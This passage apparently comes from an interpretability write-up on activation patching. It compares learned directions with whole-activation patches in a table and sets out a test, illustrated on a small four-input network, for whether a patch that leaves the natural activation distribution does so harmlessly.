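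| Place of the patch | Learned direction | Whole activation | Learned effect lost with fixed attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 88% |
| Last activation before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 0% |

The learned direction and the whole activation have similar effects at "sweet". At "cherished", the learned direction has more than eight times the effect of the whole activation, nearly all of it through attention. This doesn't show that the word normally contributes that much at this layer. At "I", the learned direction has a small effect, while the whole activation has almost none.

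Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far altered activations are from natural ones, testing the intervention in different contexts, and checking whether it switches on units that natural activations don't. They also propose a test for whether a departure from the natural distribution is harmless. The researcher fits a flat subspace to the natural activations nearest to the altered one and finds the part of the altered activation that lies outside this subspace, then adds that part to many natural activations and checks whether the output changes.

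In the four-input network, the part of the first patched activation outside the subspace is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (1, 0, 1, 0) switches on u₃ and changes the sum from 0.25 to 0.5, so the test correctly flags the patch. The test also flags the second patch, even though that patch works through the same unit as a natural activation. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a patch is harmless either, because a departure with no effect in the tested contexts may have one in others.
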